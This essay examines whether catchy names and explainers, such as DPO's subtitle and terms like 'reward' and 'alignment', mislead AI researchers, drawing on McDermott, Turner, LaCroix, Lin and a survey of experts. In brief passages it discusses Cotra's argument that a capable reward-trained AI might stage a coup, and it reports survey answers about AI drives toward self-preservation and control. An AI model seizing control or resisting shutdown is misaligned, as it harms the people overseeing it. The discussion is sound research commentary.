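# How slogans and explainers shape researchers' understanding of alignment techniques

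## What alignment techniques promise and how the promise is reported

An alignment technique is a method for getting an AI model to behave as people want. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used one, direct preference optimization (DPO), in a paper of that name subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The theorem behind the subtitle assumes that a second model, used as a reference, gives every possible answer some chance of appearing. Under that assumption, for any way of scoring answers there is a language model whose probabilities, compared with the reference model's, reproduce the scores, apart from an adjustment that is the same for all answers to a given prompt.

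A researcher can know the DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", for years without reading the theorem behind it. The subtitle is a slogan, meaning a short, memorable claim or name for a technique that people repeat without its conditions. It is so familiar that Gopalan played on it in the title of a talk about DPO's limits, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*. Other researchers learn about DPO from an explainer, meaning a video, blog post, tutorial, diagram or machine-written summary that presents a technique to people who have not read the original work. Slogans and explainers might give their audience a wrong idea of what a technique guarantees, or they might be harmless shorthand among people who know, or soon look up, the details.

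### Alignment and preference training

The word "alignment" has several meanings. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) uses it for bringing a model's outputs into line with human expectations. *Life after DPO* (Lambert, 2024), a Stanford lecture, defines it as training a model "to mirror user desires" by whatever method. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a post by a researcher on existential risk from AI, the term originally meant building an AI system that people could safely delegate to and trust not to act against them, which is a harder problem. *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’* (Grietzer, 2024) lists six problems called alignment, from reliability at specified tasks to preventing a takeover by AI agents.

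A report that a technique "aligns" a model may mean only that people tend to like the model's answers better. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* goes further, arguing that when developers call a model aligned, they mean it seems aligned to them, and they have no convincing proof that it is.

Preference training starts from a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of writing to assign probabilities to the next word of a text. Such a model does not reliably follow instructions. Xiao and Zhu note that a model given an article and asked to summarise it would probably just continue the article. Developers can correct much of this by training the model further on example answers. Examples work less well for qualities that people recognise but struggle to specify, such as tact. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the method of that name (RLHF) to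 such hard-to-specify problems.

In RLHF, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Asking them for numerical scores would work badly because they would score the same answer differently. The 2024 video *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) explained* illustrates this with the question of where Shanghai is: some people want the single word "China", and others want a full sentence. Developers then use people's choices to train a reward model, which learns to score the chosen answers above the rejected ones. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

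During this last stage, a penalty keeps the language model from straying far from the reference policy, the model as it was before preference training. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards scoring well without writing better responses. The video's presenter imagines a reward model that favours politeness and a language model that responds with an endless string of thank-yous. Rafailov and colleagues give the more technical reason that the reward model is accurate only on text like the reference policy's output.

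DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, part of a 2026 course on these methods, opens with a list headed "The promise of DPO": no separate reward model, no reinforcement learning loop, and a single formula to minimise. Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, likewise promises less computation, simpler implementation and less instability in the talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. These promises concern the effort of training, but a phrase like "a simpler way to align models" conflates that with how well the finished model behaves.

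### Guarantees, regularities and hopes

A guarantee is a claim that a technique produces a given result whenever stated conditions hold. To use one, a researcher needs to know the conditions, the conclusion and the setting in which its authors established it. The main condition in DPO's theorem is that the reference policy gives every answer some probability. The conclusion is about which scorings of answers a language model can express. The setting is purely mathematical and involves no training run or finite set of comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues did not prove that a DPO-trained model will be honest, or even that training will find the model they showed to exist.

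The DPO experiments show only a regularity, meaning a pattern that has held in the tests so far. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as judge, a DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for the PPO model. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. DPO stayed ahead, but its win rate fell by about 25 points, so the 61% is not a fixed property of the technique. The tests covered models of up to six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the paper leaves much larger models to future work.

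A hope is an expectation about cases that no proof or experiment yet covers. Xiao and Zhu describe one example, called weak-to-strong generalization. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained models at the level of GPT-4 on answers from models at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor. On 22 language classification tasks, the strong models recovered about 80% of the gap between the weak models' performance and what the strong models would have reached if trained on correct answers. This result is a regularity, while the hope is that people could supervise AI systems smarter than themselves in a similar way. Xiao and Zhu write that the field has no mature approach to this yet.

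The sentence "DPO aligns language models with human preferences" could describe the theorem, the Reddit results or an expectation about next year's models, and its grammar doesn't indicate which.

### How a condition drops out

The DPO paper itself begins to drop the conditions on its theorem. In the main text, Rafailov and colleagues state the theorem "under mild assumptions" and leave the assumptions to an appendix. In the abstract, they mention no assumptions and write that the new formulation allows them "to solve the standard RLHF problem" with a simple loss. The subtitle, "Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model," also omits the reference policy, and the word "your" extends the claim to whatever model the reader has.

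According to the abstract of the DPO paper, DPO exceeds PPO-based RLHF at controlling sentiment and "matches or improves response quality in summarization and single-turn dialogue". For dialogue, however, the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO-trained model to outperform its base model. They instead compared DPO with a method that samples 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest, which they called a "rough proxy" for PPO. They mention this substitution only in the experiments section.

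Abstracts can also become more exact from one version to another. The 2023 workshop abstract by Rafailov and colleagues compares DPO with RLHF in general, while the full paper's abstract specifies RLHF with PPO, which is what they had tested. The full paper's claim about sentiment, however, is stronger, with "exceeds" in place of "matches or exceeds".

Other people's summaries of the DPO paper differ a good deal in what they keep. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, praised the paper in *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, a letter to readers written a few weeks after the conference that published it. He explains that one can work out the reward function "(plus regularization term)" that a given language model is best at maximising. His parenthesis keeps the link to the reference policy, but he leaves out the assumption about how people choose between answers. He adds that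 DPO achieves RLHF's objective better than "most implementations of RLHF itself". The paper measured how well DPO achieves that objective on one task, writing positive film reviews with a small model, and compared it with a handful of PPO variants.

Ng's last phrase could fairly be called spin, which is reporting that makes a finding look stronger or more favourable than the results support. But Ng also calls the letter's optimism cautious and notes that the work has yet to stand the test of time. A missing condition alone is weaker evidence of spin, since a title has little room for detail and a specialist may already know the condition.

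Short summaries have the least room to state the conditions on a claim. On the learning site DAIR.AI Academy, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* calls the technique "mathematically equivalent to RLHF under certain assumptions" without naming them. Papernotes' *DPO* opens by saying that the inventors "proved mathematically" that RLHF's two later stages reduce to one formula, and gives no conditions. On social media, the claim can also become part of a larger argument. appliedAI's blog post *Direct Preference Optimization* connects the DPO paper with a tweet in which the AI researcher François Chollet suggested getting rid of deep reinforcement learning altogether.

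Longer explainers can include details that the slogan omits. Lambert's lecture shows the words "your LM is secretly a reward model" next to a formula that contains the reference policy, followed by slides on the method's weaknesses. In the roughly 50-minute video *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) explained*, the presenter says that the training problem has an "exact solution", then explains at length why nobody can compute it directly, and presents the formula for human preferences as a modelling choice. The presenter does not mention the experiments or the sizes of the tested models. Towards the end, the presenter shows a ready-made DPO tool from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and code, so a viewer could go from the derivation to a training run without seeing any experimental results.

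When an abstract leaves out a practical detail, a team that plans its schedule around it can fall behind. The abstract for direct preference optimization (DPO) promises stable training without "significant hyperparameter tuning", meaning without much adjustment of settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far each training step changes the model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a delay after DPO's release while people worked out suitable data and settings, in particular "surprisingly low learning rates". In a lecture, Lambert dates the end of that search to about the autumn of 2023, some months after the paper came out in May.

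### From wording to belief, decision and outcome

A slogan does harm or good only if its wording changes what a reader believes, that belief changes a decision, and that decision changes the final model. Each step needs its own test, because any of them can fail while the others hold.

Testing whether wording affects belief calls for an experiment that gives comparable readers the same finding in different words and asks what they think it guarantees. Trials of spin do this. Quoting a reader who holds a strong belief is a poor substitute, as the appliedAI post shows. Its writer's conclusion that supervised learning and reinforcement learning are equivalent "in this particular case" resembles the slogan, but the writer also gives a reason for it. The writer argues that the extra answers in RLHF add no new human judgement, because the model itself generates them and their scores come from the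 comparisons already collected. The conclusion may be too strong, but the writer could have reached it through this reasoning rather than from the title.

Beliefs do not necessarily determine decisions. The same writer wonders whether Chollet's suggestion was so extreme, but still disagrees with it. Organisations may also have routines that limit the effect of any one person's impression. Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, a newsletter article from late 2023, describes staff at Anthropic and OpenAI as relying on "empirical exploration" rather than clear recipes. A team that tries several methods and keeps the best can choose well even if it misunderstands DPO's theorem. To test whether beliefs affect decisions, researchers would have to record what a team believed and which results it had before it chose.

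Researchers can measure how much the choice of technique affects the result by comparing trained models. Lambert, who worked on the open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, says that the choice among DPO and its variants "matters far less than the base model and the data". If that is right, choosing one variant over another for its catchy name would change the resulting model only slightly. The choice between DPO and reinforcement learning may matter more, since Lambert also thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one.

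Counting bold claims in papers tests none of these links. Recording how many of a thousand abstracts omit their assumptions would show how researchers write, but not what readers understand. A specialist may take "mild assumptions" to mean routine conditions and check them in a minute, while a newcomer may read the same words as "always". The count could also overstate how cautious the writing is. The DAIR.AI Academy summary would count as cautious because it mentions "certain assumptions", although a reader can't learn from that phrase whether the assumptions hold for a particular model. Finding out what readers believe requires asking them, preferably with questions about cases where the conditions fail.

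## The case that slogans mislead researchers

Critics who say that slogans mislead AI researchers have mostly studied texts and programs rather than readers. They describe several ways this can happen. People may draw everyday inferences from a technical name, or repeat a claim without its original conditions. An author may suggest a broad meaning and retreat to a narrow one when someone objects. A claim may also seem established only because many people have repeated it.

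### Names that assume the result

The complaint dates from 1976, when the AI researcher Drew McDermott, in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He called such names wishful mnemonics. Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, a later admirer of the memo, explains them as names for what a programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does.

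In ordinary programming, McDermott thought it helpful to name code by its purpose, because a programmer can check whether a routine called SORT puts a list in order. But a researcher who names a routine UNDERSTAND is trying to write the first program that understands anything, and by using that name assumes what the research should establish. Such a researcher is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", McDermott wrote, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later used McDermott's phrase "wishful mnemonics" for one of the fallacies she finds in thinking about AI, according to the note *wishful mnemonics* (2023).

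As a remedy, McDermott suggests that the researcher rename the routine G0034, a meaningless label, and see whether he can still convince himself or anyone else that it carries out some part of understanding. The researcher could also choose a name that describes the mechanism, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. That name would commit him to the theory that understanding consists in finding intersections in networks of nodes, which other people could dispute.

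The test also works on terms from preference training. Suppose a team renames its reward model M17. M17 takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Training has raised that number for answers people chose and lowered it for answers they rejected. From this description, a researcher can expect M17 to predict people's choices on comparisons like the ones in its training data. The researcher can't conclude from it that M17 has learned what is good for people, or that its scores mean anything on unfamiliar text. If those conclusions seemed to follow before the renaming, it was because of the word "reward".

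McDermott wrote that the name "General Problem Solver" had caused needless excitement about "a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles". He also thought an inflated name could eventually hurt the people who chose it. He suspected that researchers in "mechanical translation" might still have had government money if they had called their work "word-by-word text manipulation".

McDermott had made a similar complaint about the AI language PLANNER. In *Why Conniving is Better than Planning*, Sussman and McDermott (1972) argued that its basic commands misled users with "powerful names whose power is only superficial", and they offered their own language, CONNIVER, as the alternative. In the 1976 memo, McDermott admitted that CONNIVER had the same fault. Its designers had called its multiple databases "contexts", as if the language made it easy to understand a sentence in context.

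These examples show that a name can imply a program does more than it does, but they provide little evidence of how many researchers believed this. McDermott's best evidence is his own experience, since, as Ireson-Paine notes, he admits to the mistakes he ridicules. He also ends the memo by calling most AI workers "responsible people" who know the pitfalls and produce good work in spite of them.

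The memo sketches one case in which a false impression changes what people do. A researcher finds the shortcomings of the first version of a program and then acts as though he had already written the second, which discourages others from working on the problem. Ireson-Paine thought in 2009 that this still happened. But the researcher is a satirical type, so the sketch illustrates a possible harm without documenting one.

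### Everyday inferences in alignment research

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, applied McDermott's argument to alignment in a 2024 essay, *Dreams of AI alignment*. He lists words that he thinks distort people's reasoning, including "reward", "agent", "utility", "optimal", "objective", "power-seeking" and "optimization pressure". He also warns about ordinary terms such as "training" and "learning".

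"Reward" is the clearest case. In everyday speech, a reward is something the recipient wants. In reinforcement learning, it is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust a model after the model has acted. In the simplest version, the adjustment is

change in parameters = learning rate × reward × (direction that makes the action more likely)

A large reward therefore makes the model more likely to act the same way again. The formula doesn't require the model to represent the reward, let alone want it. Turner says that people who call a model "incentivized" by its reward have the causality backwards, because "reward optimizes the AI, but AI probably won't optimize the reward". The trained model might come to seek reward, but that is a hypothesis about what training produces, and this wording makes it seem true by definition.

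Turner finds a similar problem with the term "discount rate". During training, developers often multiply later rewards by a factor below one for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. A reader might conclude that the trained model itself discounts later rewards at that rate. That would require the factor to have become part of how the model judges plans. It would also require the model to judge plans with a single formula that adds up value over time, which Turner says people conveniently assume.

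Other entries on the list work in the same way:

- People call a trained model an "agent" and so suggest that it has a will, often only because its developers used a technique from reinforcement learning.
- "Objective" can mean the formula that training minimises or whatever governs the finished model's choices, and an argument can pass from one to the other unnoticed.
- Discussions of a "simplicity prior", meaning a tendency of training to find simple solutions, lead people to debate whether a scheming model would be "simpler" than a well-behaved one. Turner complains that some of them do so without knowing the research on which solutions training actually favours.

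Turner grants that some of these terms are useful and that researchers need some to communicate, but he asks people to replace them at least in private thought. His substitute for "optimal" is "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations", which means roughly that further training no longer changes the model. He later agreed that the phrase was impractical for conversation.

Turner also makes a much stronger claim, that a lot of the case for accident risk from AI "comes down to a set of subtle word games". He advises readers not to trust the alignment community's concepts if they have time to check them. When a reader challenged the claim about word games, Turner replied that he had been mentioning a separate belief and had not meant the essay to support it.

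In the same exchange, Turner did point to one argument, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra argues that if an AI trained on human feedback becomes very capable, a coup would eventually maximise its reward under most interpretations of "reward". Turner objected that Cotra relies on that word to predict how the AI will behave outside training. Without it, he thought, she would find it harder to justify favouring particular guesses about the AI's long-term goals. A critic replied that the argument still holds if a literal phrase replaces "reward".

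The essay convincingly shows that certain inferences are invalid. Anyone can check from the update formula that a model need not want its reward, but Turner relies on his experience of the community to judge whether alignment researchers commonly infer that it does. The phrase "maximize expected reward" might suggest that the model consciously expects something, but Turner said he was not claiming that this had confused the field. He listed it so that people could practise spotting a possible mistake before making it.

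### One word for two audiences

McDermott and Turner are mainly concerned with researchers who mislead themselves. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) consider what happens when researchers share a word with journalists, investors and the public. A polysemous word has several related meanings. Usually nobody gains from the ambiguity, as with "newspaper", which can mean a company or a bundle of paper. Polysemy is strategic when a word has a narrow technical sense and a richer everyday one, and the speaker benefits from the ambiguity.

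LaCroix and colleagues compare it with insinuation. They write that when George W. Bush cited the Dred Scott case as an example of a wrong Supreme Court decision, he hinted that he would be willing to see *Roe v. Wade* overturned. He could deny the hint because he had not officially said anything about abortion.

They coin the word "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for a version of this that they find throughout AI. A person glosslights by using a technically redefined word in a way that evokes its familiar meaning, while still being able to deny that meaning by pointing to the technical definition. One of their examples is "hallucination". The everyday word suggests a mind that misperceives, but a researcher criticized for that suggestion can answer that the term just means a kind of output error.

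A researcher can glosslight without intending to deceive anyone, because they may sincerely mean only the technical sense of a word and still benefit when others hear the everyday one. According to LaCroix and colleagues, the effect can arise from an ambiguous word, an audience whose members understand it differently, and institutions that reward attention. They argue that the moral question is whether the misunderstanding was foreseeable. Researchers who borrow an everyday word could have coined a new one, and by now researchers know how the public understands "hallucination". LaCroix and colleagues therefore hold researchers collectively responsible for foreseeable, serious and avoidable consequences, and don't accept scare quotes or a footnote as a defence.

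LaCroix and colleagues make a similar argument about "alignment." In public and policy debate, the word suggests moral harmony between AI systems and human values. In technical work, developers usually measure alignment through narrow stand-ins, such as a reward model's scores or a model's compliance with a set of constraints. Developers can therefore hint at an ethical assurance while committing only to a particular method or test score. They add that developers of older, rule-based AI programs would have called unexpected behavior a bug, while "misalignment" makes a similar defect sound like a philosophical mismatch between human values and a machine's objectives.

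LaCroix and colleagues give good evidence that both senses of these words circulate, setting technical definitions beside headlines and company descriptions that plainly rely on the everyday meanings. They give less evidence that authors retreat under challenge, since they cite no case of someone making a broad claim and then withdrawing to the narrow sense after an objection. The closest is a disclaimer in a footnote to a paper on language models that its use of words like "thought" and "deception" doesn't imply any equivalence with humans. But a disclaimer included from the start may also help a careful reader.

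Their argument also applies more to outsiders than to specialists. They quote the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, who holds that such terms are ordinary technical vocabulary among AI specialists and "no harm is done". They extend Rehak's account and don't dispute this point, but they remark that it is sometimes unclear whether prominent researchers believe the human-like descriptions themselves. Researchers can also be outsiders to neighbouring subfields. An expert in computer vision who reads that a language model is "aligned" may know no more than a journalist about which measurement the claim is based on.

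As a practical aid, LaCroix and colleagues offer literal replacements for two dozen or so common terms, including these:

| Term | Replacement that LaCroix and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|
| Alignment | How closely a model's outputs match what its developers or users prefer |
| Honesty | Reliability on specific benchmarks |
| Scheming | Text conditioned on a goal, which a model produces under certain prompts or incentives |
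| Hallucination | Output that diverges from the training distribution |
| Introspection | Statements about its own workings that a model makes without access to them |

They describe the list as a communication aid and accept that specialists may need the usual shorthand. Some of the replacements are useful. For example, readers who see "reliability on specific benchmarks" will ask which benchmarks, a question they may not think to ask when they see "honesty".

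Other replacements in the table have problems too. The table describes a hallucination as a departure from the training distribution, but elsewhere in the paper LaCroix and colleagues say that a model that invents a citation is producing a sequence that is statistically likely given that distribution. The replacement for "introspection" is more troublesome because it rules out a positive result in advance. Researchers have proposed testing for introspection by checking whether a model can report facts about itself that a stronger model cannot work out, even from the first model's training data. A deliberately unflattering name can therefore assume the answer just as a wishful one does, whereas McDermott's G0034 leaves the question open.

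### How an analogy becomes a folk theory

A slogan can also mislead when people repeat it outside the argument in which it made sense. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) describes how such phrases turn into folk theories, which are informal pictures of how a system works that guide what people expect of it. Lin uses "folk" to describe the kind of explanation, not the education of the person giving it. A researcher may hold both a technical account and a folk theory of the same model.

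In Lin's account, someone proposes an analogy for a limited purpose, other people repeat it without that purpose, and a description of one feature becomes a general account of what language models are or could become. "Stochastic parrots", for example, began as shorthand for a broad critique of large models that covered their scale, the origins of their data and the harms of human-like synthetic text. The claim that models stitch words together without reference to meaning was one part of that critique. Similarly, when the writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, he was comparing it to lossy compression.

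Lin grants that each folk theory contains some truth and tries to identify the distinction that people miss. "Just autocomplete" accurately describes the main training task, but it doesn't fully describe the finished product, which may have had further training and may use search tools and stored documents. In one test of factual questions, GPT-4's accuracy rose by between 33% and 49% when its prompts included retrieved information. A person who knew only the slogan would have no reason to ask whether the system could look things up.

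Flattering slogans can mislead in the other direction. Lin mentions descriptions of language models as "superhuman reasoners" and discusses a 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above doctors using conventional resources, but doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two points above those doctors, a difference that was not statistically significant. A hospital that bought the system because of the model's solo score might have been disappointed.

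Lin applies the same analysis to the common picture of alignment training as a removable filter over a neutral model, and to publishers' rules on AI. The publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science both say that AI systems cannot replicate "human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this puts a sweeping theory of machine cognition into a rule for authors, when the relevant question is how reliably a given system performs a given task.

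The policies are the closest Lin comes to evidence that folk theories affect decisions, but they are only suggestive. They contain sentences that fit a folk theory, but Lin does not show that their writers got the idea from a slogan, or that they would have written different rules without it. Some of the criticised sentences are also fair warnings, such as the psychologists' statement that language models "can generate content that is linguistically but not scientifically plausible". It is also unclear whether the policies change behaviour. Lin cites an analysis in which about 70% of journals had adopted rules on AI, but there was no detectable difference in AI-assisted writing between journals with rules and those without.

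Lin's paper is a perspective article with no data of its own. It is convincing on what the original analogies covered, which anyone can confirm by reading them. It gives less support for the claim that their limits were lost as the phrases spread, because Lin seldom traces a phrase through particular texts to show where this happened. The short summaries of DPO that omit the theorem's assumptions are better evidence that conditions drop out, since a reader can compare each summary with the original paper.

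### Repetition in place of evidence

Claims can gain authority as they pass from one paper to another. In *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Tianqi Kou, Dana Calacci and Cindy Lin (2025) examine "social claims", which are statements in machine-learning papers about what a method will do for people or make possible. They argue that such claims build up a "historical legitimacy", so that a researcher can gain credibility or funding by citing earlier papers for a benefit, even if the benefit never appeared. They attribute this partly to a habit that Lipton and Steinhardt described in 2019, in which junior scholars cite the older work of senior ones.

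Repeated citation could make a claim about alignment seem better supported than it is. For example, one paper's introduction might say that a technique aligns models with human values and cite an earlier paper. If a third paper cites both, a newcomer finds two references for the claim, although the only evidence is whatever the earliest paper measured, which may have been a win rate on summaries.

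LaCroix and colleagues describe a wider loop that includes the press. Researchers introduce a term, journalists reasonably adopt it because it appears in academic papers, and companies and other researchers then take up the familiar term. Once the term is established, objecting to it takes more effort than using it. For example, someone who says that language models don't hallucinate must first explain what is wrong with the word, or listeners will think the speaker is mistakenly denying that the models make errors.

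Both accounts are arguments about how repetition could work. To show that it does, researchers would have to follow a claim through its citations, check at each step whether the cited paper contained evidence for it, and then find out whether the extra references made readers more confident in the claim. Kou and colleagues leave tracing the causal links between social claims and harm to future work.

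## The case that slogans do little harm and some good

Critics of slogans have mostly examined texts, so two replies are still possible. Researchers who use a term every day may stop noticing its ordinary meaning, in which case a misleading name does them little harm. Memorable wording may also help people find, remember and test a piece of work. Either reply could be true without the other, since a name could mislead nobody and still be useless.

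### Losing the everyday meaning through use

Several people defended the first view in the replies to *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner's essay against suggestive names. One of them, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, agrees that the terms are suggestive and that people who never look past them to the training process will run into trouble. But he thinks the terms "aren't that bad" for someone who has worked with them in a technical setting long enough to stop making the old associations.

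Greenblatt denies that much of the case for accident risk from AI rests on word games. He points out that showing "reward" misleads some people is little evidence that a particular argument depends on the word. He replied that Cotra's argument about reward and coups still holds if a literal term replaces "reward", though he allows that the word might make the argument look stronger than it is.

He doubts Cotra's argument because developers could train a second copy of the model to recognise actions that people have labelled as bad, and he sees no particular reason why this monitor would fail. His own objection is not about vocabulary. He also thinks many other arguments for accident risk are poor, but he blames careless reasoning and bad predictions.

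Turner still thought much of the case depended on word games. He also doubted that the relevant people agree about the terms, since some of them coined the terms and still use them. Greenblatt's substitution is a better test than either man's impression of the field, but they discussed it for only one argument.

Another commenter defended "expectation", a word on Turner's list. In probability theory it means a weighted average:

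expected reward = sum over outcomes of (probability of outcome × reward for outcome)

An even chance of a reward of 10 or nothing has an expected reward of 5, whether or not anything anticipates it. The commenter was confident of meaning only this, and didn't want to add a disclaimer every time to avoid a sneer. The commenter proposed policing arguments rather than language. If someone uses a loaded term to reach a wrong conclusion, a critic can unpack the term and show the mistake. Until then, people should assume the speaker isn't confused.

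Turner answered that he already works roughly in this order. He talks to people first, and decides they are confused only if he finds mistakes in their reasoning that match their words. He added that such language is especially hard on new researchers, and estimated that he had lost about 3,000 hours to "word games", or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. This is only his own estimate, but it counts against the idea that technical practice is enough protection, because Turner had plenty of it.

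A different commenter had the impression that senior safety researchers, and people who had worked a lot with real models, were confused much less often. Most of the muddled conversations they remembered involved very junior people. They blamed recruitment, because junior people bring in even newer ones and have little time to explain anything except by analogy. This fits the view that researchers become less confused with practice, although people who stay confused may also leave before they become senior.

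A user called "mesaoptimizer" was less sure about the senior researchers, suggesting that some of them might have settled on a mistaken reading long ago and that others might then have adopted it out of deference.

Keeping two meanings apart can also take effort. One commenter described keeping two interpretations in mind when hearing such terms: a charitable guess at the speaker's meaning and the commenter's own. The commenter said this takes so much working memory that it is basically impossible when tired, and suggested asking the speaker for a concrete example as a fallback.

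Another defence is that most people's misunderstandings matter less because a field's success depends far more on its best members than on its average ones. Its proponent thought that only a handful of people understood arguments about AI risk well enough to avoid the pitfalls. The defence is plausible for inventing a technique but less so for using one, because average teams also train models, and each has to decide what the technique will do for it.

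### Easier to find and remember

Turner's literal substitutes are long, and one reader objected that thinking in very long phrases leaves less working memory for new ideas. A short name avoids this problem and may also help people recall the work later.

*Every scientist is a memory researcher* (Madan, Hainselin and colleagues, 2015) applies findings from memory experiments to scientific writing. People remember concrete words better than abstract ones, and they remember an item that stands out from the rest of a list. Researchers read many papers over several months, so a distinctive one is more likely to come to mind when they write. A title phrased as a question may also help by getting readers to think about the problem for themselves. By this reasoning, the DPO paper's subtitle is useful even to someone who has forgotten the theorem, because "secretly a reward model" is enough to find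 the paper again.

The same research also gives a reason to worry, because people tend to remember emotional words and pictures better than neutral ones, but often at the expense of the context. They may better remember something intrinsic to an emotional word, such as its colour, but they are worse at remembering an unrelated word paired with it. Madan and colleagues warn that readers may remember an amusing anecdote and forget which paper it came from. If a striking slogan works like an emotional word, readers could remember the slogan and forget its conditions. But these experiments tested memory for words and images, not for the assumptions of a theorem.

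Catchy wording can also make a paper harder to find. Hartley's article on missing data in psychology journals was given the title "More sex please, we're psychologists". His original title, which began "Were there any sex differences?" and went on to mention the missing data, would have been more useful to an interested reader. Citation counts give mixed evidence about which style works. *Title does matter*, a study of 30 journals in medical laboratory technology, found that papers whose titles state a finding were cited more, but an earlier study by Jamali and colleagues found that they were cited less.

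### Titles that state a finding

Medical editors have argued for decades about whether a title should announce the result. *Do declarative titles affect readers' perceptions of research findings?* (Wager, Altman and colleagues, 2016) gives examples using an imaginary drug. A descriptive title, such as "Anticox versus placebo in Green's syndrome", gives the topic and design, while a declarative title, such as "Anticox reduces pain in Green's syndrome", gives the finding. Many journals forbid declarative titles, but a few encourage or require them.

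Richard Smith defended declarative titles when he edited *The BMJ*. He thought people would long since have forgotten the tabloid headline "Freddie Starr ate my hamster" if it had been "Freddie Starr and my hamster: a personal account". *ACP Journal Club* put the conclusion in each title to help busy doctors keep up with the literature.

On the other side, Jeff Aronson wrote that declarative titles mislead at best, and that at worst "they may enshrine a falsehood as a permanent truth". Jonah Rosner called them "impudent and imprudent". Neville Goodman looked at reports of studies with active verbs in their titles and found that, of 24 with the word "prevent", eight described treatments that had only made a disease less common.

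The leading general medical journals mostly avoid titles that state results. In a sample of 500 articles from 2011 to 2020, *Content and form of original research articles in general major medical journals* found that no more than 2% of any journal's titles mentioned results. The practice is still disputed, however, and *Crafting Informative Titles in Medical Articles* advises authors to use only titles that state results.

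Goodman's count, which he meant as a criticism, also shows an advantage of bold titles. He could catch the eight exaggerations because "prevents" commits an author to a claim that readers can check, whereas a title like "Anticox versus placebo" contains no claim that could be false. The DPO paper's subtitle is also declarative, and it drew a public challenge in Gopalan's talk.

This advantage depends on the correction reaching the people who remember the claim. Wager and colleagues quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who observed that frequent repetition makes people believe falsehoods because familiarity is hard to tell from truth. A declarative title repeats the paper's conclusion and shows it to readers before they have seen any evidence. But Wager and colleagues' own small trial found no significant effect of title style on readers' confidence in a result.

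A title can also state a finding boldly but omit its conditions. Among 156 journals that had published newsworthy Alzheimer's research, *What's not in the news headlines or titles of Alzheimer disease articles?* found only eight that required authors to name the species they had studied. Without that detail in the title, a reader may not realise that the study was done in mice. DPO's subtitle similarly omits the reference policy, which makes its claim harder to test because a critic first has to work out what the claim is.

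### Too little explanation

Many researchers may have heard too little about alignment, rather than too many exaggerated claims about it. If so, a catchy name that gets an idea noticed could be worth some loss of precision.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent systems with different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. In the results section, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. More than a third therefore knew at least something about the idea, and others had heard the name. The abstract understates the experts' knowledge by reporting that only 21% had heard of it.

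The correct figures still show a gap. About 58% had at most heard of "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, while only 2% were that unfamiliar with logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

The experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

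A correlation of that size is weak. Squaring it gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The sample included safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field also attended. Their jobs explain both their knowledge and their concern, and they rejected the claim that the risks are overstated far more strongly than the other experts did.

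The sample has other limits as evidence about AI experts in general. Field sent the survey to 1,090 people, mainly authors at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. People interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, so the gap in the wider field could be larger.

Field's survey also included a small experiment that tested more directly whether reading about AI risk changes people's views. Participants read one randomly assigned passage and rated the same statements before and after. The passages included a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to establish an effect. The reading took under five minutes, so the experiment doesn't rule out that longer exposure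 changes minds.

People can also have an idea without knowing its name. About half the experts agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although most of them barely knew the term "instrumental convergence".

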